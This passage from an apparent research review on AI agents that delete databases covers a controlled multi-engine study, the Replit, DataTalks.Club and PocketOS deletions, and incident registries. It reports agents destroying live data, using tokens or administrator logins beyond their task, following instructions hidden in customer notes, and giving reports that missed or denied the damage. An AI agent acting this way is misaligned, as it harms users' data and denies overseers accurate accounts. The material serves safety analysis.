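5. In a later drill, the harness reloads the original data, repeats the agent's successful commands and checks that they do the same damage. It then loads the snapshot. The protected rows come back, so the trial does not count as a permanent loss.

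ClickHouse can also restore a dropped table. On these two engines, agents with default permissions destroyed protected rows in 66 of 72 trials of this task, and the drill recovered the rows in all 66. On PostgreSQL, which has no such undo by default, 29 of 36 trials ended in permanent loss.

The researchers added the drill after seeing the first results, because the harness had failed to run one during the original trials. The low figures for Cassandra and ClickHouse in the next table depend on the drill. "Original rows" leaves out the backup copy, a distinction the researchers also added later. Nearly every percentage is based on 432 trials.

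| Engine | Permanent loss, default permissions | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original rows lost, default permissions | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
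| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | 6.2% | – |

In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under default permissions, the agent destroyed only protected rows in the backup copy, and the originals survived. Most of these trials came from the task above, in which the agent did what the user literally asked. Whether that was an error depends on whether the user would have allowed it, which the study could not determine because it had no real users.

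Some of the differences between engines come from how the researchers set them up. On Valkey, the live data was in the database where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 trials with a loss, the agent meant to empty the test database but had not switched to it, so it emptied the live one. On MySQL, the researchers cleared the change log before each trial. A complete log on a real server might have allowed a recovery.

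Least privilege stopped the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all of it. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because the agent could still delete or change individual rows. Between a third and just over half of the remaining losses on those four engines came from agents obeying the instruction hidden in the customer note. In the full-disk task, agents that were not allowed to drop or empty a table deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

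The trials are also not fully independent. Repeating a trial with a different random seed gave the same result for permanent loss in 94–96% of cases, so each engine effectively has about a dozen independent tasks. That is too few to show a clear effect of least privilege on any single engine.

### Comparing engines with models

With default permissions, permanent loss ranged from 0% to 15.5% across the nine engines and from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models. These ranges are about equally wide, so they do not show that the engine affects permanent loss more than the model does.

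The preregistered comparison counted attempts, meaning any destructive commands, whether or not they worked. It did not measure losses. The share of trials with an attempt ranged from 35.9% to 62.0% across engines, a spread of 26.2 percentage points, and from 50.0% to 56.4% across models, a spread of 6.4. The spread across engines was 4.1 times as large, so the engine seemed to matter more than the model for attempts.

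A range over nine engines will usually be wider than one over four models, even if engines and models matter equally. When the researchers simulated that case, the typical ratio was about 1.5, and 3–10% of simulations gave 4.1 or more. The measure also counted deletions and updates that the user had requested, which made the models look more alike. And it missed some commands for changing data on Valkey and OpenSearch, which made those engines look safer. Later recounts gave lower ratios:

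| What the ratio compares | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, all core tasks, as preregistered | 4.1 | 1.7 to 14.9 |
| Attempts, all core tasks, with the missed commands | 2.9 | 1.2 to 8.3 |
| Attempts, hazard tasks only, with the missed commands | 1.9 | 0.9 to 5.2 |
| Attempts, only the five engines that every main model could use | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Permanent loss, all core tasks | 1.1 | 1.0 to 2.4 |

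The ratio for hazard tasks is inconclusive because its interval includes 1, the value at which engines and models vary equally. The drop to 0.4 suggests that much of the original difference was due to skill. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of the ordinary tasks, often because they used the wrong command language. Agents without the skill to make a precise change could still empty a whole database.

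Three of the seven hypotheses met their decision rules, including the preregistered comparison of attempts. The other two were that vendors' backups reduce permanent loss and that least privilege beats the denylist, though the second held only for changes to a table's structure. Both of these results follow largely from how the researchers set up the test. The scripted mistakes did not support the hypothesis that the same mistake often has different results on different engines, and the tests with live agents did not show that hidden instructions work equally well on every engine. Some agents used an administrator's login they had found in the data, though not in the task designed to test this.

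The remaining hypothesis concerned the agents' own reports. The automatic scoring found no usable account of the damage in 172 of the 739 trials that caused it (23%), just short of what the decision rule required. After rereading the reports that the scoring had flagged, the researchers lowered the figure to 149 trials (20%). In 123 of those, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had run out of turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26 missed or denied the damage. For example, several agents reported emptying the test database when they had emptied the live one. The true figures could be higher, because nobody reread the reports that had passed the automatic check.

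An operator who learns of mistakes only from the agent's report would therefore miss at least a fifth of these cases. Comparing the data before and after each session would find them without the agent's help.

### How much the study supports

The study shows that recovery can prevent permanent loss however often the agent errs. On Cassandra, agents with default permissions destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of trials, and snapshots restored every one. A model that made twice as many mistakes of the same kind would still have caused no permanent loss. But Cassandra takes these snapshots only for certain commands. With least privilege, one agent changed protected rows with an ordinary update, which triggers no snapshot, and the original values were permanently lost.

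But the study does not show that the environment matters more than the model. All six models were small, and a wider range would probably have increased the differences between them. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks with built-in hazards. After excluding runs in which the model was incapable, it found harmful actions in 78.6% of runs by Qwen3.5-9B, one of the four main models in the database study, 73.4% by a version with about 44 times as many parameters, and 54.7% by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's workplace tests found a larger improvement between two of its own models. A wider range of recovery settings would also have increased the differences between environments, since the live agents never worked with a prepared backup.

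A model can also have a low rate of permanent loss because it is less capable. Granite-4.1-8B had the lowest rate, but it completed only 21% of the ordinary tasks on OpenSearch, while the two most capable models there completed 79% and 90%. In the hazard tasks on OpenSearch, those two caused permanent loss in 27% of trials, and the two weaker models did so in 6%.

The study hardly tests blast radius or severity, because losing one protected row counts as much as losing all of them. Small losses may not count at all, since an agent that deletes ten rows at random has about an 82% chance of hitting no protected row (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). When the task was to repair a failing report, agents deleted live orders but no protected rows in 19 of 612 trials.

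The experiment also barely tests detection latency. The scripted layer compared immediate recovery with recovery after ten minutes, but only on four engines where waiting made no difference. For the live agents, the drill ran seconds after the mistake. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes by default. By the undo-window formula, if mistakes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, about half of the dropped tables would still be recoverable, but at an average of 4.2 days only about one in 760 would be. At the longer delay, ClickHouse's permanent loss could rise from 3.9% to nearly 15.7%, its rate before any recovery, which was the highest of the nine engines.

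The experiment also used synthetic data on single servers, which leaves out much of what makes recovery hard, such as changes that other people make later. The researchers, who make a database tool called LibreDB Studio, paid for the study themselves and report no commercial ties to the vendors. They planned a human audit of the automatic scoring but did not report it because they had not documented it well enough.

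### An experiment that would vary all four quantities

*Always-On Agents* found no shared benchmark for comparing agents' recovery methods, but two experiments from October 2026 used methods that a better test could include. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task in pairs with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault that hid the confirmation of a completed action. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the faulty runs. The pairing distinguishes between agents that cannot recover and agents that could not do the task even without the fault.

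In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated information during simulated household tasks. After zero, one, two or four actions, they split each run into two copies and refreshed the information in only one. They found that a refresh could rescue a failing run or spoil a successful one. Splitting runs would let researchers vary detection latency while keeping the mistake the same.

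A test of the strong form could use three settings for each quantity:

| Quantity | What changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The model | Small, mid-range, leading |
| Reversibility | How the database keeps old data | No undo, a 7-day undo, a separate backup |
| Blast radius | What the agent's login can change | One customer, 100 customers, all customers |
| Detection latency | When someone able to respond learns of the mistake | After a minute, a day, ten days |

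This gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 4,050 results with 50 different tasks. The agents would need to do only 1,350 runs, about a seventh as many as in the database study, because the researchers can split each run into three copies after the agent has finished, one for each detection latency. Fifty tasks run once each would be more informative than a dozen tasks repeated many times. The best models may make too few mistakes to study, so the researchers should also plant some and analyse them separately.

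The recovery should follow the rules of a realistic drill, with scripted customers placing orders while a mistake goes unnoticed. A simulated clock would avoid the ten-day wait. The tool descriptions should not mention the undo, because agents act more freely when they know they can undo their actions. Before the runs, independent reviewers should decide which actions the user would have allowed, to settle cases like the deleted backup. Researchers should also set prices in advance for lost records, wrong data and staff time, so that they can measure the loss in money.

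The choice of settings could still decide the result, since latency might look more important only because the test varied it more. Ten days is 14,400 times as long as a minute, while the loss rates of the four main models in the database study differed by less than a factor of six. The settings should therefore cover the range that operators face, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile in a survey of companies that use agents.

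A further comparison would test the permission rule. Before seeing any results, operators would rate each kind of action for reversibility, blast radius and detection latency, while researchers measured error rates in separate trials. The researchers would then use each ranking to choose a tenth of the actions to require approval in a new set of tasks. The results would support the strong form if approvals based on the operators' ratings prevented clearly more loss than those based on error rates, and would count against it if they prevented no more.

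## Checking the claim against recorded incidents

Until somebody runs that comparison, real incidents are the main evidence of how much damage agents' mistakes do outside the laboratory. Three deletions of live databases are unusually well documented because the people who lost the data wrote about it. In all three, the data seemed at first to be permanently lost but was later recovered.

### Three deleted databases

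In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the software platform Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he wanted a front end for a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, had warned eleven times in capital letters against changing anything. After some queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands. The development and live versions of the application shared one database, so the commands erased the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

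Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July, which dates the deletion to the day before. SaaStr does not give the time of discovery. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he then recovered the data himself. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses database changes.

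Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 26 February 2026. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of them in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he combined the two, which saved $5 to $10 a month.

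The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, and the agent loaded it. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, which seemed reasonable to him, so he let it run. But the loaded state file listed the live course platform, so the command removed the platform's network, servers and database, along with two and a half years of students' work.

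Grigorev noticed within about an hour, when he found the site down. The database's automatic snapshots were gone too. AWS support found a snapshot he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it held 1,943,200 rows.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for their bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent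 deleted it with one call in nine seconds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered everything. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies off-site in case of disasters.

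### Who held the copies

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What seemed to be left | Nothing, according to the agent | No snapshots | A three-month-old backup |
| What saved the data | The platform's rollback | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Railway's own backups |
| Who could start the recovery | The user | AWS | Railway |
| Time until the data came back | No exact time | 24 hours | More than 30 hours |

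Kaya and colleagues, who introduce their database experiment with these cases, point out that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. So whether a deletion was irreversible depended on the access of the person trying to undo it. Grigorev could not undo his deletion, but an AWS support engineer could.

The cases also suggest that operators can misjudge reversibility in both directions. Before the deletion, Grigorev would have called his database restorable because AWS took a snapshot every night. Crane, after his own loss, had good reason to call it permanent, but he was wrong. This weakens the argument that operators can judge reversibility in advance more reliably than they can estimate an error rate. A recovery drill would have exposed Grigorev's problem. He now runs one every night, using a program that builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it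 can read the data.

At Railway, reversibility depended on how a deletion request arrived. Someone who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a volume deleted by a program that sent the request directly could not be restored this way. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. It also disputes Crane's complaint that it offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab writes that they existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

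These mistakes still caused harm despite a full recovery. The DataTalks.Club platform was down for a day, and Grigorev now pays AWS about 10% more for the faster support he bought that night. Crane spent the day after the deletion helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In the expected loss formula, the providers' copies turned what would otherwise have been U, the loss nobody can restore, into delay and repair work.

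An operator should not count on such copies when deciding what an agent may do. Neither Grigorev nor Crane knew that their provider had one. Grigorev got help after paying for priority, and Crane after raising a public alarm. A customer who did neither might have waited longer or got nothing.

Crane stresses that he was using the most capable model available. The incident shows that a good model with explicit rules can still misuse a token that permits everything. It does not show how often this happens, because a deletion that happened once in a million sessions would still have made the news.

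### A television series and a data leak

In October 2026 an AI agent was reported to have caused a loss that no provider could repair, but the company affected denied that AI was involved. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the claim, which came from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. They said that the production company of *The Challenge Sverige*, a competition show on the Swedish channel TV4, had let an AI agent onto a server, where it erased the finished season a month before the premiere. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error and a failed backup, but no AI involvement. TV4 is an interested party, but the original claim has no named source. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentioned the denial but kept the AI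 in its headline.

The case is therefore not evidence about agents, but it does show why a working backup matters. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. Re-editing compensates for the lost edit but doesn't restore it, and it has pushed the premiere into 2027. The loss would have been the same whether a person or an agent had deleted the edit.

Backups cannot undo a leak. In the Meta incident of March 2026, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When an engineer followed its advice, a large amount of company and user data became visible to unauthorised staff. The exposure lasted over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and Meta gave it the second-highest of its internal severity ratings. Meta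 said that the data did not leak outside the company (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*).

The agent had only posted a message, which anyone could have deleted. A permission rule based on the three axes would probably have allowed the post, since a forum post reaches few people and does no damage by itself. The harm came from a person trusting wrong advice, so a more accurate agent would have been better protection.

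### Four collections of incidents

A single case cannot show what is typical, so several groups have collected many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed reports of agents misusing files. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued failures and security findings of many kinds. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built ROGUE-AI, a system that collects incident reports and re-enacts the incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them.

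| Collection | Where the cases come from | What a case needs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| File misuse | Mostly GitHub issues; also forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database | Misuse of files that the user had not explicitly requested | 290 |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, research and the press | A source and a word-for-word quotation that support it | 487 |
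| ROGUE-AI | Web searches by AI agents | A confirmed report, and an action the agent chose | 199 |
| Human-agent failures | Two public databases of AI incidents | A deployed agent and actual harm to people who used or met it | 695 |

The collections overlap, so nobody should add up their totals. The Replit deletion appears in at least three of them.

The file study classified 158 of its reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. Among those of the 207 with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% wholly and 17% partly), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. These outcomes were much worse than those of the three database deletions, probably because hosting companies don't keep copies of files stored on people's laptops.

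The cases with unknown outcomes could change the result. Suppose the outcome was known in 150 of the 207 cases, and 60 of those were unrecoverable. The true share of unrecoverable cases among all 207 could then be anywhere between 29% and 57%.

In the Agent Incident Registry, 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent involved actual harm. That figure mostly reflects how the records came about. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 cases that arose in use, but in only 5 of the 285 that researchers demonstrated or disclosed. Excluding records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the 24% to 40%. The registry separately lists 36 records in which, as at Meta, a person acted on what an AI system had written, and 31 of these led to actual harm.

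ROGUE-AI started with 253 reports. Its checks corrected 76 of them and found two that sources contradicted, including the one about the television series. Of the 199 incidents that qualified, 72 had caused harm in real use. Sixty-two of those 72 involved no attacker. Data was lost in 32 and disclosed in 10. Researchers had also carried out 89 demonstrations on commercial products, and all but one of these involved an attacker, so someone who studied only the demonstrations would conclude that attackers cause nearly all the harm.

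To estimate how many cases their search had missed, Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records it had not selected, and found that 23 met their criteria. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, they missed about 230 cases, or a quarter of the qualifying cases in the two databases. Their definition of an agent is also broad, and includes the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023. Many of their cases therefore provide little evidence about tool calls.

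### What a record of failures can test

Records like these can show that a kind of failure happens, and they can refute general claims, such as the idea that a careful instruction is enough to stop an agent. They can also suggest causes, which ROGUE-AI tested by rebuilding 96 incidents as simulations. Nearly all the simulations had a second version that lacked only the supposed cause. Five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it.

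In the Replit simulation, the agent had to fix a bug and could run the project's tests to check its work. The tests emptied the live database in one version and used a temporary database in the other. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the runs in the first version and in none of 15 in the second. Separating the databases limited the blast radius, but it also lowered the error rate, because running the tests is a mistake only if they destroy live data. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to either effect alone.

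Other results from ROGUE-AI support reducing errors. A warning that named the danger and its consequence lowered the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the rate stayed at 83% to 98% with a note of the same length that left the danger out. The warning did not change what the agents could reach or undo. In 23 of the simulations, including one of a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, only older or weaker models caused harm. Better models seem to make these mistakes less often, but each simulation had at most 15 to 30 runs, so the current models could still make them up to 11% to 20% of the time.

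Incident collections cannot supply an error rate because they leave out the actions that went well. ROGUE-AI's count of qualifying incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more error-prone, but people may also have used them more or reported more of their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their registry to estimate failure rates or the effect of safeguards. They note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has a similar limit.

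Incident collections also make detection look faster than it is, since they omit failures that nobody has noticed. In the file study, users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, and later in 10%. In the other 8%, security researchers reported the problem while the affected user was still unaware. The collection would show the same 83% if people noticed only half of all file misuse at once and a fifth of the rest ever came to light. Out of every 100 cases, 60 could then reach the collection, and users would have noticed 50 of those at once. The studies of silent failures, some of which lasted for weeks, make such a gap between the recorded and true rates plausible.

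### How selection can make reversibility look decisive

Suppose a careful agent and a careless one each perform reversible and irreversible actions. Every mistake costs $200 in repairs or permanent losses. People report 20% of the irreversible mistakes, because they are angry or need help, but only 1% of the mistakes they can undo themselves.

| Agent | Kind of action | Tool calls | Error rate | Mistakes | Public reports |
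|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reversible | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Careful | Irreversible | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Careless | Reversible | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Careless | Irreversible | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 400 |

The careless agent loses an average of $4 per call and the careful one 20 cents, and neither average depends on whether the action is reversible. Replacing the careless agent with the careful one would therefore cut an operator's losses by 95%. Of the 840 reports, however, 800 (95%) concern irreversible actions, and each agent accounts for exactly half. Someone who had only the reports would wrongly conclude that reversibility decides the damage and that the choice of agent hardly matters.

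Selection can also make the public record understate irreversible harm. A leak of private data cannot be undone but often goes unnoticed, whereas a deleted database takes a website down within seconds. The 32 cases of data loss and 10 of disclosure in ROGUE-AI therefore do not show that agents destroy data three times as often as they leak it.

### What an incident report would need to include

The PocketOS accounts are among the most detailed available, but they include only some of the information needed to check the strong form of the claim.

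| What to record | What it measures | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| How many similar actions the agent took, and how many were wrong | Error rate | No figure |
| What the agent's login could reach, and what the mistake damaged | Blast radius | The whole Railway account; one volume with its backups |
| When the mistake happened, when somebody noticed, and when someone able to respond knew | Detection latency | Railway's chief executive knew within ten minutes |
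| What came back, who restored it and how long it took | Reversibility | All data, restored by Railway after more than 30 hours |
| The total loss in money, including repairs and harm to others | Severity | No figure |
| How the case became public | Selection | The founder's own post |

Such gaps are common. Kumar and colleagues left agents' access rights and financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources recorded them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports rarely give consistent details of which actions an agent needed approval for or how far it could act.

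The number of actions should be the easiest gap to close, since the harness can count every tool call. In the invented example, that count would show which agent was careless, because one had 420 reports from 200,000 calls and the other had 420 from four million. It would not correct the false impression about reversibility, because the reports would still omit most of the mistakes that people had undone. To find those, an operator would have to check a random sample of all the agent's actions, including those nobody had reported.
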